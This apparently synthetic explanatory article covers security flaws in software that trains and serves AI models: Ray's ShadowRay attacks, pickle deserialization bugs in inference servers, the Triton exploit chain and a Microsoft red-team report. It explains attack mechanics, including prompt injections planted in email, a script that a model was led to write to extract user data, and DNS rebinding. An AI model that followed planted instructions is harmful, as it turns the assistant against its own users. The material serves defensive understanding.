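# Vulnerabilities in the software that trains and serves AI models

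## The software a model runs on and what an attacker gains from it

An AI model is stored as a set of files full of numbers, called weights, and it does nothing until other programs load it, send it requests and return its answers. ML infrastructure is the software that trains, stores, serves and connects a model. The term does not cover the weights or the model's behavior. Most of this infrastructure is ordinary software, such as web servers, file parsers, job schedulers and databases. Like other software, it contains vulnerabilities, which are mistakes in code or configuration that let an outsider do something the operator did not intend to allow. An attacker who exploits one can take over the machine that runs a model without having to manipulate the model itself.

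A system's attack surface is every point where an attacker can send input or take data out. For a chatbot with an upload button, that covers the text box, the button and every program that later opens the uploaded file. *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a report from a security laboratory at the Chinese company Tencent, describes recent model servers, agent-building platforms and cluster tools as a new class of network-facing software, which individuals and small teams with little security expertise often run.

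### One request, layer by layer

Suppose a customer asks a shop's chatbot about a late parcel. The shop's web application adds some instructions, and perhaps the customer's order history, then sends the text to a model gateway, a service that passes requests to several model providers and holds the keys to them. These keys are secret strings that identify the shop as a paying customer. Anyone who copies them can run models at the shop's expense, and anyone who controls the gateway can read the prompts and answers that pass through it. Yang and colleagues point to two routes of attack. A web server may accidentally expose a configuration file containing the keys and the addresses of the providers an organisation uses. Or an attacker may tamper with a popular gateway library, which puts malicious code in the path of every request.

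If the shop runs its own model, the gateway forwards the text to an inference server, a program that loads a model onto processors and answers requests to it. vLLM and Ollama are two common ones. The inference server keeps the weights in memory and handles text from many customers at once. *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (2026) looks for bugs at this layer by fuzzing, which means sending a program automatically varied input until something breaks. It argues that the effort is worthwhile because many users and applications share one server, so a single failure can affect all of them.

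What an attacker gains depends on how much access they get. An inference server without a login lets strangers use expensive processors for free. Remote code execution, which means running commands of one's choice on someone else's machine over a network, gives an attacker much more. On an inference server, it lets them copy the model's weights, record customers' conversations and install programs. Stolen weights are worth nothing to a thief if anyone can download the model, but a model that a company trained privately, or tuned on its own records, may be among its most valuable files.

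The inference server usually runs inside a container, a package that gives a program its own view of files and the network but shares the core of the operating system with other containers on the same machine. The container limits what an intruder sees at first, but operators commonly put into it the passwords and cloud credentials that the program needs, for instance to fetch weights from storage, so a break-in often gives access to systems outside the container. The container runs on a GPU machine, a computer with graphics processors that do the model's arithmetic. An intruder who controls this machine controls every container on it and can easily make money by using its computing power to mine cryptocurrency.

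### The training side

Training needs other programs, which customers never see. A cluster framework such as Ray spreads one job over many machines. Jobs consist of code, so anyone who can submit one can run programs across the cluster. A notebook server such as Jupyter lets researchers write and run code from a web page, close to the data. Notebooks tend to accumulate passwords that researchers pasted in to run queries. An experiment tracker such as MLflow records the settings and results of each training run and often stores the finished model files.

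An intruder who breaks into the training software can alter training as well as gain access to processors, data and credentials. Editing the training data, or replacing a stored model file with an altered one, changes how the model later behaves for all its users, and fixing the vulnerability does not undo that change.

Many of these programs carry out any request that reaches them, on the assumption that only colleagues can connect. A system's security boundary is the line inside which it trusts every request. For a cluster framework that runs any job sent from the office network, the boundary is the edge of that network. A single setting can expose such a program to outsiders. Binding to all interfaces means configuring a service to accept connections from any network the machine is on, not only from the machine itself, and a developer who does this with Ollama on a rented cloud server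 may open it to the whole internet. The usual remedy is token authentication, which refuses any request without a secret string issued to authorised users. A Jupyter server, for example, by default rejects a browser that lacks the token the server generated at start-up.

Servers left open in this way are hard to count. *Ollama in the Wild* (2026), which tracked openly reachable Ollama servers for a year, criticises earlier counts for relying on a single scan. One scan cannot distinguish a server exposed by mistake and fixed the same afternoon from one that stays open for months.

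### Two ways into the same chatbot

Most public discussion of attacks on chatbots concerns the prompt. In a prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in text that the model will read. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a scammer who targets an assistant that summarises email. The scammer sends a message with hidden text telling the assistant to ignore its earlier instructions and show the user a malicious link. The attack works because language models often fail to separate instructions from data, and it lets the scammer do whatever the assistant can do. An attack on the inference server that runs the assistant exploits a bug in the server's code instead, and can give the attacker control of the machine.

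The paper comes from Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks the company's own products to find weaknesses before outsiders do. In the team's experience, the two kinds of weakness also need different testing and repair. A prompt that draws a harmful answer once may not do so again, and nobody can say with confidence why it worked. A conventional vulnerability is usually reproducible and fairly easy to grade, and a corrected version of the software removes it. The team knows of measures that reduce the risk of prompt injection, but none that eliminates it.

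One of their case studies shows the second route. The testers attacked a generative AI application that processed video with an outdated version of FFmpeg, a free program for decoding and converting media. They used server-side request forgery, which means tricking a server into sending requests to addresses that the attacker cannot reach directly. For example, a website that fetches a picture from any address a visitor supplies may fetch a page from the company's internal network. The testers scanned the services that the application used, then built and uploaded a malicious playlist file. This kind of file lists the addresses where the pieces of a video are stored, and the program that opens it fetches the pieces. The testers then checked the replies for details of internal resources, which an attacker might have used to gain higher privileges inside the system.

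None of the steps in this attack involved the model. The product team installed a secure version of FFmpeg and moved the component into an isolated environment without network access, so that an attacker could not use another bug of the same type to send requests to other systems. Bullwinkel and colleagues do not name the product or say how far into the internal network the testers got, so the case shows that a route into the network was open, but not that anything was stolen.

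An attack can also combine the two routes. In another Microsoft operation, the testers learned the names of internal functions through prompt injections written in a language for which the model had little training data. They then used a planted instruction to make the model write a script that called those functions, and ran the script to extract private user data. This attack is hard to classify under either route alone, because the model wrote the script but the damage came from a system that let the script run.

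### The same bugs since 2017

Researchers were looking for security flaws in the code, rather than in the learning algorithm, well before chatbots. *Security Risks in Deep Learning Implementations* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2017) examined Caffe, TensorFlow and Torch, three frameworks that developers used to build and train models. A model might take little code to write, but TensorFlow had more than 887,000 lines and used 97 Python modules, and Caffe depended on more than 130 outside libraries. The team found dozens of flaws, largely by fuzzing, and 15 of them received a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities. All 15 were in components that the frameworks depended on, and 11 were in the image library OpenCV, including a memory error listed as CVE-2017-12597.

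Most of these bugs only crashed or hung a program, but one in OpenCV was more serious. A BMP image file records the number of colours in its palette, and OpenCV copied that many entries into a space with room for 256 without checking the number. A file with a larger number overwrote neighbouring memory. The team used such a file to make a sample image classifier built on Caffe open a remote shell, which lets an attacker run commands on the victim's machine. They also pointed out that an attacker who can overwrite memory can change the classifier's output, which other researchers were then trying to do by subtly altering the image.

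Xiao and colleagues divided the attack surface into malformed inputs, malformed training data and malformed models, and attackers still use all three. More vulnerabilities have been recorded since then, and Lai, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied 3,049 in *On Security Weaknesses and Vulnerabilities in Deep Learning Systems*. The types of mistake have changed less than one might expect. In *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026) collected 295 security advisories that mention language models or the tools around them, published on the code-hosting site GitHub between January 2025 and January 2026. They found no new class of coding weakness. Code injection, in which a program runs an attacker's input as code, was the most frequent, with 24 cases. There were 22 cases each of command injection, the same mistake with operating-system commands, and unsafe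 deserialization, in which loading saved data can run code hidden inside it.

This is somewhat at odds with Yang and colleagues, who hold that the worst risks in AI components are seldom injection flaws and more often open access to processors and leaked keys. The two findings probably concern different things. An advisory records a defect in a published package, and an operator who leaves a sound program open to the internet has created no such defect to report. Counts of advisories therefore tend to understate the simplest form of exposure.

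### How many vulnerabilities attackers use

The catalogue as a whole gained more than 100,000 entries between January and mid-November 2026, over twice the total for 2025. *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (Loupia, 2026) reports this from figures by VulnCheck, an American company that sells data on vulnerabilities. VulnCheck attributes most of the new finds to researchers working with AI. Counts differ slightly by method. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) gives VulnCheck's tally on 13 November as 100,222 and another tracker's the next morning as 97,664.

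Few of these flaws are ever used in a known attack. The share has stayed near 1.4%, or 1,363 entries in VulnCheck's list of exploited vulnerabilities for 2026, according to KIberblick. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) calculates this share by dividing the number of exploited flaws added to the list in a period by the number of CVEs published in the same period. Many of the added flaws were published months or years earlier, and many of this year's flaws are too new for anyone to have recorded an attack, so the percentage does not give the odds that a flaw published in 2026 will be exploited. Because the number of published CVEs has doubled while the share has stayed steady, the number of exploited flaws has also roughly doubled.

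Other counts show slower growth. Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, cites figures from the network company Cisco showing that published vulnerabilities rose 105% in a year while additions to the KEV catalog rose 37%. The KEV catalog lists vulnerabilities that the US cybersecurity agency CISA has evidence attackers are exploiting. The catalog is far from complete. It listed only 12 of the 61 flaws that attackers used in the first half of 2026 against VulnCheck's honeypots, which are decoy systems that record what attackers do. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that Google's researchers, using an even narrower count, found 141 exploited vulnerabilities from January to August, compared with 127 in all of 2025.

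A CVSS score rates a vulnerability's severity from 0 to 10 but does not measure whether anyone exploits it. A flaw that lets any stranger run code without logging in can score above 9 on the day of publication and never be used in an attack. A CISA directive of June 2026 has US federal agencies consider instead whether the system is reachable from the internet, whether the flaw is in the KEV catalog, whether an attacker could automate the attack, and whether it gives partial or full control. In the worst case, according to KIberblick, the agency has three days to fix the flaw and must also check whether someone has already broken in.

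AI products account for only 28 of the 495 exploited flaws that VulnCheck added to its list in the first half of 2026. The affected products include Ray, MLflow, Ollama and the gateway LiteLLM. VulnCheck also watched intruders break into honeypots running Langflow, a tool for assembling AI agents from ready-made parts. The intruders collected credentials, probably for services such as OpenAI and Claude, installed cryptocurrency miners and tried to move on to other machines. These were thefts of money and access, and nothing in VulnCheck's account suggests that the intruders were interested in the models. However, R Street's *Lessons Learned from the “ShadowRay” Campaign* lists corrupted models, along with stolen credentials and hijacked servers, among the possible results of an attack on Ray clusters disclosed in 2024.

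## Ray clusters: the ShadowRay attacks and the dispute over whether Ray was at fault

Ray is an open-source cluster framework that began at the University of California, Berkeley. The company Anyscale developed it and sells a hosted version. According to the Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Welcomes Ray*, teams use Ray to process data and to train and serve models, on anything from one machine to thousands.

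One machine in a Ray cluster, the head node, keeps track of the others and of which processors are free. A developer sends it a job, and Ray's scheduler divides the work among the machines. Jobs can arrive over the network through the Jobs API, a programming interface in Ray's web dashboard. Each job contains a command, which might start a week of training or list the files in a folder. Ray runs the command without restricting it, because researchers constantly need to run code they have just written.

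For most of its history, Ray did not check who had sent a job. The security firm Bishop Fox (2023) reported this to Anyscale on 28 August 2023, and the missing check was listed as CVE-2023-48022, with a CVSS score of 9.8.

The severity of the gap depends on who can connect. If an operator binds the dashboard to all interfaces on a machine with a public address and no firewall, anyone on the internet can submit jobs. A normal request to the job submission feature is then enough for remote code execution, without malformed input or a programming error.

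Bishop Fox found that such a visitor could delete other people's jobs, read files and gain access to the operating system of every machine in the cluster. On Amazon's cloud the damage could go further, because Ray's machines had full permissions over virtual machines and file storage by default. Ray's documentation described an optional certificate check, but the check could not give different users different rights, so an administrator could not let a colleague view the dashboard without also letting that colleague run code.

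### The first campaign

Attackers had been using open Ray dashboards for months before anyone reported it, according to Oligo Security's *Thousands of publicly exposed Ray servers compromised* (March 2024), which named the campaign ShadowRay. Oligo sells software that monitors applications while they run. Its researchers could trace much of what the intruders had done because Ray's dashboard displays a history of past jobs.

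The oldest trace of the attacks was a reverse shell, a connection that the victim's machine opens to the attacker, letting the attacker run commands on it. It dated from 5 September 2023, eight days after Bishop Fox's private report and more than two months before the CVE became public. The attackers could have learned of the weakness without a leak, because Ray's documentation explains how to submit a job.

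Oligo found hundreds of compromised clusters. Their machines held passwords for production databases, private keys for logging in to other computers, and tokens for OpenAI, Slack, the payment company Stripe and the model-sharing site Hugging Face. With a Hugging Face token, a thief could replace a company's published model with an altered one. For most of these credentials, Oligo shows only that the intruders could have taken them. The job histories do show that intruders stole password hashes, the scrambled form in which Linux stores passwords. Oligo also warns that intruders could have stolen models or corrupted them during training, but describes no case of either.

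The attackers clearly used the machines to mine cryptocurrency. One attacker's account ranked 148th of 3,216 in a mining pool, a group of miners who share their earnings.

Oligo estimated that the machines and computing power the attackers might have compromised were worth "almost a billion USD". This figure does not measure the victims' losses or the attackers' earnings. Oligo does not set out the full calculation, but it says that renting a machine with graphics processors from Amazon could cost as much as $858,480 a year, or $98 an hour. At that price, a billion dollars would rent about 1,165 machines for a year, or about 2,000 for the seven months since the first trace.

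Hundreds of clusters could contain that many machines. But $858,480 is the top of the price range, so the total is right only if nearly all the machines were among the most expensive on offer or there were many more of them. The victims' real losses would be the stolen processor time, the cost of cleaning up and any misuse of the credentials. Oligo gave no figure for these.

### Anyscale's argument and Oligo's reply

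Anyscale had already explained why it did not consider the missing authentication a vulnerability. After researchers published five CVEs for Ray in November 2023, Anyscale announced fixes for four in *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023). It did not consider the fifth, CVE-2023-48022, which covers the missing authentication, to be even a bug.

Because Ray exists to run arbitrary code, Anyscale draws the security boundary around the whole cluster and makes the operator responsible for keeping untrusted machines outside it. Under this model, anyone who can send the dashboard a request is already inside the boundary and can run code by design. Anyscale illustrated this with one of the four bugs it had fixed, in which a malformed web address made the dashboard execute code. Anyone able to send that address could already run the same code through an ordinary request, so the bug gave them no additional privilege.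 By the same reasoning, the lack of a login gives an attacker no additional privilege either.

This works for the malformed address, but less well for the login, because authentication is one of the ways a system decides who is inside the boundary. A stranger gains no privilege from an unprotected dashboard only if reaching it already makes them an authorised user, which is the point in dispute.

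Anyscale also feared that a built-in login would offer a "facade of security", and that users would trust it instead of isolating their clusters. The company accepted that others might reasonably disagree, and promised to add authentication in a future release as an extra layer of defence.

The CVE Program's public catalogue marks CVE-2023-48022 as "disputed", meaning that someone contests the entry and the program takes no position on who is right.

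Oligo replied that many users had never made the choice that Anyscale held them responsible for. Ready-made deployment templates on GitHub bound the dashboard to all interfaces, and according to Oligo, so did Ray's official guide for Kubernetes, a widely used system for managing containers. Containers usually need this setting to communicate with one another, and it exposes the dashboard to the internet only if someone also opens a route from outside. But it removes one of two barriers, and users who did not know that the dashboard could run commands had little reason to check the other. The industry experts Oligo consulted had not heard of the Jobs API.

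Oligo also argued that the dispute hid the danger. Many vulnerability scanners skip disputed CVEs, and Google's public vulnerability database had no entry for this one. Oligo has a commercial interest in pointing out what scanners miss, but the missing entry was a matter of record. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) reports that the database listed the flaw by November 2025. Ray still had no corrected version, so a scanner that found the flaw could not recommend an update.

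Attackers could reach these clusters from the internet only because the operators had broken Anyscale's isolation rule. Following the rule would have prevented the attacks, but the operators of hundreds of clusters did not follow it. Despite Anyscale's concern about false confidence, a login could hardly have left these clusters worse off, because they had neither isolation nor authentication.

### ShadowRay 2.0

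In early November 2025, Lumelsky and Elbaz of Oligo found a different group exploiting the same flaw. Traces suggest this campaign may have begun in September 2024. The attackers, who used the name IronErn440, kept their scripts on the code-hosting site GitLab. After Oligo reported them, GitLab removed the account on 5 November, and by 10 November the group had moved to GitHub. The group lost that repository on 17 November and opened a new one the same day.

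To find victims, the attackers sent jobs to addresses across the internet. Each job contained a command to contact a server that the attackers were monitoring, so they could see which machines had run it. They then used Ray's own scheduler to spread through each cluster, with a script that got a list of the working machines from Ray and submitted a job to each one. This required no further vulnerability or stolen password, because Ray is designed to distribute code to many machines. When a script failed, the attackers could read the error messages in the job log and fix the script.

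The group tried to stay hidden. Its scripts limited mining to about 60% of a cluster's processors and gave the mining program the name of a routine system process. On one cluster, the miner occupied 23.9 gigabytes of graphics memory while Ray's dashboard showed the graphics processors as idle. Infected machines fetched updated scripts every 15 minutes. The scripts also shut down rival miners and blocked their connections, so several groups had evidently found the same machines.

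Lumelsky and Elbaz believe that a language model wrote some of the scripts. They cite pointless status messages and explanatory comments, one of which reads like an answer to a specific request. These stylistic signs are plausible, but human programmers write such messages and comments too.

According to the same report, more than 230,000 Ray servers were exposed to the internet, up from a few thousand at the time of the first campaign. Oligo had confirmed only a portion of these as vulnerable or compromised, and some were honeypots. The size of the increase is uncertain. Lumelsky and Elbaz elsewhere describe it as tenfold, using data from Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, but that would put the earlier number near 20,000.

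### An attack through the browser

Both campaigns depended on operators who had left clusters open to the internet. CVE-2025-62593, published on 26 November 2025, put developers at risk even if their clusters were not exposed in this way. OSV's *CVE-2025-62593* (2025), the entry in Google's vulnerability database, gives it a CVSS version 4 score of 9.4.

A developer trying out Ray on a laptop can set the dashboard to accept connections only from that laptop. But the developer's browser also runs on the laptop, and it runs code from every site the developer visits. Two defences were supposed to keep that code away from Ray. Browsers enforce a same-origin policy, which limits what a page from one site can do with another. Ray also rejected any request whose User-Agent header began with the word "Mozilla". This header identifies the program sending the request, and browsers normally send one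 that begins with that word.

In *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing*, a post for Anyscale, Saglam (2026) explains how an attacker could get past both. Web standards allow a script to change the User-Agent label. Firefox and Safari permit this, but Chrome does not, so the attack failed in Chrome.

The attacker gets around the same-origin policy with DNS rebinding. DNS translates a site's name into a numerical address. After the developer opens a page on the attacker's site, the attacker changes the site's DNS record so that the same name leads to the developer's own machine. Because the name has not changed, the browser treats the local Ray dashboard as part of the attacker's site and lets the page's script send it requests. The script submits a job, and Ray runs it. The developer only has to visit the attacker's page or a page that carries the attacker's advertisement.

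A browser can reach other machines as well as its own, and SC Media's *Critical vulnerability in Ray framework allows remote code execution* (2026) notes that attackers can use the flaw against Ray instances elsewhere on the victim's network. This weakens the argument from network isolation, which assumes that requests from inside the network can be trusted. Browsers on an office network run code from outside websites, and a firewall that blocks every incoming connection does not stop requests that start inside. Ray's developers in effect accepted this when they wrote the "Mozilla" check, which refused certain requests even from the same machine.

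Ray 2.52.0, released the day the CVE appeared, replaced that check with proper controls on requests from web pages. Snyk's *Missing Authentication for Critical Function Affecting ray package* (2026) describes a flaw, disclosed in February 2026, that still let a web page delete jobs or shut down services on a dashboard without authentication. Version 2.54.0 fixed it.

On 17 August 2026 CISA added CVE-2025-62593 to the KEV catalog. US federal agencies had until 20 August to fix it, as The Next Web reported in *CISA orders a three-day patch*. Saglam called the listing accurate and stressed that every release since November 2025 contained the fix.

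The best-documented attempt to exploit CVE-2025-62593 could not have worked. It came from RondoDox, a botnet (a network of hijacked devices) that tried 174 different exploits between May 2025 and February 2026, according to records from honeypots run by the security company Bitsight. According to Godinho's *RondoDox Botnet*, the operators first tried this exploit on 24 November 2025, two days before the CVE was published, because a demonstration of the attack was already public. But they sent their requests with a User-Agent header that began with "Mozilla", and the vulnerable versions of Ray rejected such requests.

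The mistake is also odd because a botnet that contacts an exposed dashboard directly does not need a browser. With a different label, the requests would have been the same kind of unauthenticated job submission used in the ShadowRay attacks. Godinho's observations therefore show that criminals took up the new flaw quickly, but not that anyone carried out the browser attack. The observations end in February 2026, six months before CISA's listing.

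### Authentication arrives, switched off

Version 2.52.0 also added the authentication that Anyscale had promised two years earlier. All of a cluster's machines and users share one token. Saglam (2025) explains in *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray* that Ray checks the token on requests to the dashboard and on most messages between the cluster's machines. Token authentication also stops the browser attack, because a page from another site cannot read or guess the token.

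Anyscale's old worry about false confidence still partly applies. The token never expires, and Ray sends it over an unencrypted connection. If an operator put a dashboard on the open internet and relied on the token alone, an eavesdropper could copy the token and use it to run code.

The 2025 announcement described the feature as an "opt-out", but operators had to switch it on, and in August 2026 Saglam still called it "currently opt-in". VulnCheck filed CVE-2025-34351 against this default on 26 November 2025. VulnCheck's *anyscale ray token authentication disabled by default insecure configuration* lists the flaw with a score of 9.3. The US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) shows that VulnCheck rejected the entry on 2 December at the request of MITRE, the organisation that runs the CVE Program. The stated reason was that the entry did not identify a valid vulnerability under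 "the vendor's product security model". A later note adds that it conflicts with CVE-2023-48022.

The CVE Program's two decisions are hard to reconcile. It kept the 2023 entry for missing authentication and marked it as disputed, but had the 2025 entry for much the same weakness removed. Duplication would have justified the removal, but the reason originally given was the vendor's own security model. If that is sufficient reason, a vendor can keep a weakness out of the catalogue by documenting it as intended.

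Ray has since begun to change this default, as Jupyter did years earlier. Version 2.59 turns on token authentication for local clusters, so Ray creates a token automatically when a Python script starts a new cluster on one machine. Pepy.tech's download statistics page, *ray*, dates this version to 2 October 2026. An operator who starts a head node from the command line without a token still gets an unauthenticated cluster and a warning, according to Ray's documentation.

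Version 2.61 is due to extend the new default to every cluster. According to its documentation, a head node without a token will fail to start unless the operator has explicitly disabled authentication. In late November 2026, the newest release on PyPI, the main public index of Python packages, was 2.60.1. Clusters of many machines, which the ShadowRay attackers wanted most, could therefore still start without authentication by default.

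Older versions will also stay in use for some time. In pepy.tech's quarterly figures, the eight most downloaded releases were all between 2.53.0 and 2.58.0 and made up just over half of all downloads. All eight contain the fix for CVE-2025-62593, and all leave authentication off by default. Most of that quarter fell before version 2.59 came out, and the figures include downloads by automated build systems, so they do not show how many clusters run each version.

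## Inference servers: copied code, chained bugs and interference between users

An inference server must answer requests from customers or their applications, so an operator cannot isolate it as completely as Anyscale asks users to isolate Ray. But it also has internal connections that no customer should reach. Large models often need more memory than one graphics processor has, so the server runs as several processes, sometimes on several machines, that pass requests and results to each other. Many servers use ZeroMQ, a free messaging library, for this traffic.

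### How loading a pickle runs code

A Python program holds a request as an object, a structure in memory that may contain text, numbers and other objects. To send the object to another process, the program turns it into a sequence of bytes, and the receiving program rebuilds it. Pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects, does this in a single line of code. It can handle almost any object because a pickle contains instructions for rebuilding the object as well as the data. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the reporting of vulnerabilities, explains that Python carries out those instructions as it loads the pickle. Whoever writes the pickle chooses which Python functions the instructions call, so an attacker can choose one that runs operating-system commands.

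Inspecting the object after loading the pickle does not help, because by then the code has run. LMDeploy, an open-source inference server, checked that each message was of the expected type, but according to VulnCheck's *LMDeploy Remote Code Execution via Unsafe Pickle Deserialization*, it did so only after Python had finished loading the pickle.

Pickle is safe enough when a program loads only data it wrote itself. But ZeroMQ's Python version has a function that receives a message and unpickles it in one step. Developers used this function on sockets (where a program accepts connections) that were open to the network and required no login. Anyone who could connect to such a socket could run code on the server by sending one message.

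### ShadowMQ

Oligo Security, the company that named ShadowRay, first noticed this combination in 2024 in Llama Stack, Meta's framework for applications that use its Llama models. Its researchers then found nearly identical code in vLLM, SGLang, NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM and Modular's Max Server. In November 2025 they published the cases under the name ShadowMQ.

Oligo says the flaw spread because developers copied code from one project to the next. The evidence is clearest for SGLang, whose vulnerable file begins with the words "Adapted from vLLM". Modular's server borrowed from both vLLM and SGLang. Llama Stack was only the first place where Oligo looked, although The Hacker News (2025) describes the flaw there as the root cause of the others. Oligo does not document that vLLM or TensorRT-LLM took the code from Llama Stack, and two teams could easily have picked the same convenient function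 independently.

In October 2024, Meta fixed the flaw by switching to JSON, a text format that holds only data such as words, numbers and lists. Modular fixed it in June 2025 by switching to msgpack, a compact binary format. Both changes remove the cause, because a message can no longer carry instructions.

NVIDIA instead added signatures to the messages in May 2025. The sender computes a short code, called an HMAC, from the message and a secret key, and the receiver rejects any message whose code is wrong. This blocks senders who don't have the key, but a process that has it can still send a malicious pickle, so an intruder on one machine could probably use the key to reach the others. Also in May 2025, the vLLM project made a rewritten engine the default, which protects operators unless they switch back to the old one.

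Oligo also searched the internet for the bytes that begin every ZeroMQ connection and found thousands of exposed sockets, some of which clearly belonged to working inference servers. But ZeroMQ is a general-purpose library, and these bytes don't show whether the program behind a socket loads pickles, so the number of vulnerable servers is unknown. Oligo demonstrated code execution on TensorRT-LLM and Modular Max in videos. It reported no real-world attacks but warned that intruders could mine cryptocurrency, as attackers had on Ray clusters.

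### SGLang after ShadowMQ

Two projects had not fully fixed the flaw when Oligo published its findings. Sarathi-Serve, a research framework from Microsoft, was still vulnerable, and SGLang's fixes were incomplete. SGLang matters more because its users include large cloud providers and AI companies.

Researchers kept finding the same mistake in other parts of SGLang. In March 2026, CERT/CC described two features that loaded pickles from unauthenticated sockets and a script for replaying crash records that loaded them from files. Orca Security scored the two socket flaws at 9.8 because the sockets accepted connections on all interfaces by default, though only after an operator had enabled the relevant feature. Version 0.5.10 fixed all three flaws. In May, CERT/CC published three more, including another socket that loaded pickles. CERT/CC's *SGLang contains a vulnerable pickle deserialization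 vulnerability through the expert-parallel subsystem* (2026), published on 16 July, describes yet another pickle flaw, in a backup component for models that run across many processors. When CERT/CC published the May and July flaws, the maintainers had not responded to it and there was no patch.

By the end of July, CERT/CC had reported six more flaws, again unpatched. One let attackers bypass a filter that SGLang's developers had added to make pickles safer. The filter rejected any pickle that called a function on a list of dangerous ones, but the list was incomplete, so attackers could use a function missing from it. Another flaw, unrelated to pickle, let a stranger make the server send out all of the model's weights if the operator had set no access keys. The maintainers had started to replace pickle with msgpack, but SGLang still used pickle by default.

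That autumn, an intruder broke into NEAR AI through a remote code execution flaw in SGLang, according to the company's *Security Incident Report* (2026). The intruder took over one inference server and used it to reach other systems. They downloaded account details of about 100 users, along with the chat histories, settings and logs of 18 AI agents. The logs exposed access keys belonging to two customers. NEAR AI found no sign that the intruder had opened stored conversations in its private chat service.

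On 8 November the intruder could also have watched requests as the server processed them, including those in NEAR AI's confidential mode, which the company sells as a way to keep prompts private using protected hardware. The inference server has to read a prompt to answer it, so an attacker who controls the server can read it too. SGLang had several kinds of remote code execution flaw by then, so the intruder may not have used a pickle.

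### LMCache and the key-value cache

Simply copying the ZeroMQ call cannot explain every case. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-26220* (2026), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes how the LightLLM server loaded pickles from untrusted senders over WebSocket, a web protocol, rather than ZeroMQ. CipherWatch's *KTransformers AI Inference Framework Exposes Unauthenticated RCE via Pickle Deserialization* (2026) reports the same mistake with ZeroMQ in another project.

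The flaws in LightLLM and LMDeploy, and one of those in SGLang, were in features that split the stages of answering a request between machines. For example, one machine might process the prompt while another generates the answer. Every such feature needs a new internal connection, and pickle is the quickest way to send objects across it.

The same mistake turned up in October 2026 in LMCache, a program that stores and shares the key-value cache of servers such as vLLM. A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer of the model computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value. The model uses these lists when it processes later tokens, to determine which earlier parts of the text are relevant. The server saves them in the cache so that it does not have to recompute them for every new token of the answer.

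The server can also reuse the saved lists for other requests. If a thousand customers send questions that begin with the same page of instructions, the server can process that page once and load the result each time. Subbarao, McGehee and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Valkey Large Object Module*, explain that graphics memory is too small for all the saved lists, so operators move some of them to ordinary memory or to a store that many machines share. LMCache manages these transfers. When it runs as a separate server, it needs a socket so that the inference processes can reach it.

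That socket had no authentication, and one type of message contained a pickle. The security company JFrog disclosed the flaw on 7 October as CVE-2026-105192, with a score of 9.8 for servers that other machines can reach. By default LMCache accepts connections only from its own machine. But according to The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026), the project's own Kubernetes example opened the socket on all interfaces, much as Ray's templates had done. The official container images also ran the program as root, the account with full rights.

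The oldest affected version dates from October 2025, five months after the public fix for the same problem in vLLM, the server that LMCache most obviously complements. No patch was available on the day of JFrog's disclosure, but there was one by 16 October. According to OffSeq's *LMCache* (2026), version 0.5.6 replaces pickle with msgpack and accepts only data types on an approved list. This is safer than SGLang's filter because if the developers forget an entry, the program rejects a harmless message instead of running a harmful one. The new version also limits the example deployments to local connections and no longer runs the containers as root.

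### The Triton chain

*Breaking NVIDIA Triton*, published by the cloud security company Wiz on 4 August 2025, explains how an outsider without a login could combine several flaws to take over NVIDIA's Triton Inference Server. The attack started with an error message.

Triton runs models from many frameworks and has a component, called a backend, for each. The Python backend, which some other backends also rely on, uses one process to receive requests and another to load and run the model. The two processes exchange data through shared memory, a region that both can read and write. The region's name includes a long random identifier that an outsider could not realistically guess.

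An attacker could get the name by sending a request too large for the region. Triton replied with an error message containing the full name.

A documented Triton feature made the leaked name useful. To save time, a client can give Triton the name of an existing shared memory region to read the input from and write the output to, instead of sending a large input over the network. Triton did not check whether the region belonged to the client or to the server itself. An attacker who supplied the leaked name could therefore read and overwrite the backend's private memory with ordinary requests.

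This memory also held the messages that the two processes sent each other, and pointers, which record where other data is in memory. An attacker who changed a pointer could make the backend read or write outside the shared region. An attacker could also forge messages. Wiz says these methods could give an attacker full control of the server, but it withheld the details of the takeover, so the public evidence for that step is weaker than for the memory access.

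Each flaw has its own entry in the catalogue, and none scored 9 or higher, the critical range. NPAV's *NVIDIA Triton Inference Server vulnerabilities overview* lists the oversized request, CVE-2025-23320, at 7.5. Wiz's *CVE-2025-23319* gives 8.1 for the write outside the permitted memory, and BeyondMachines gives 5.9 for the corresponding read, CVE-2025-23334.

These scores are not all low, but they understate the danger of the combination. An attacker can't use the name of a memory region if the server blocks outsiders from opening it, and a missing ownership check is hard to exploit if no outsider knows a name to supply. Each weakness removed the obstacle that made the other fairly harmless. A team that ranked its repairs by individual score could easily have left the error message for later.

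Wiz reported the chain on 15 May 2025, and NVIDIA acknowledged it the next day. NVIDIA fixed it in version 25.07, 81 days after the report. GCVE's *CVE-2025-23319* (2025) reproduces a CISA assessment that lists no known exploitation. CISA made that assessment two days after publication, which is too early to show much about what attackers did later.

### When valid requests interfere with each other

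Any web service that loaded pickles from strangers, or gave them access to its private memory, would be as vulnerable as these servers. *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing*, published in May 2026 by a team from the University of Maryland and New York University, describes a search for failures that arise from how inference servers share work between customers. Graphics processors are expensive, so a server processes many customers' requests together in a batch and reuses parts of the key-value cache. It may also serve several adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that tune one model for different purposes. Mistakes in this sharing can let one customer's request affect another's.

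The team built a fuzzer called GRIEF to find such mistakes. GRIEF varies a whole schedule of requests, including when each one arrives and whether the client cancels it or disconnects, whereas an ordinary fuzzer varies a single input, such as a file. It monitors response times and changes in the cache, and keeps the schedules that put the server under unusual strain. The team assumed that the attacker is a normal customer who sends only valid requests and cannot see the server's internal state or pick a victim.

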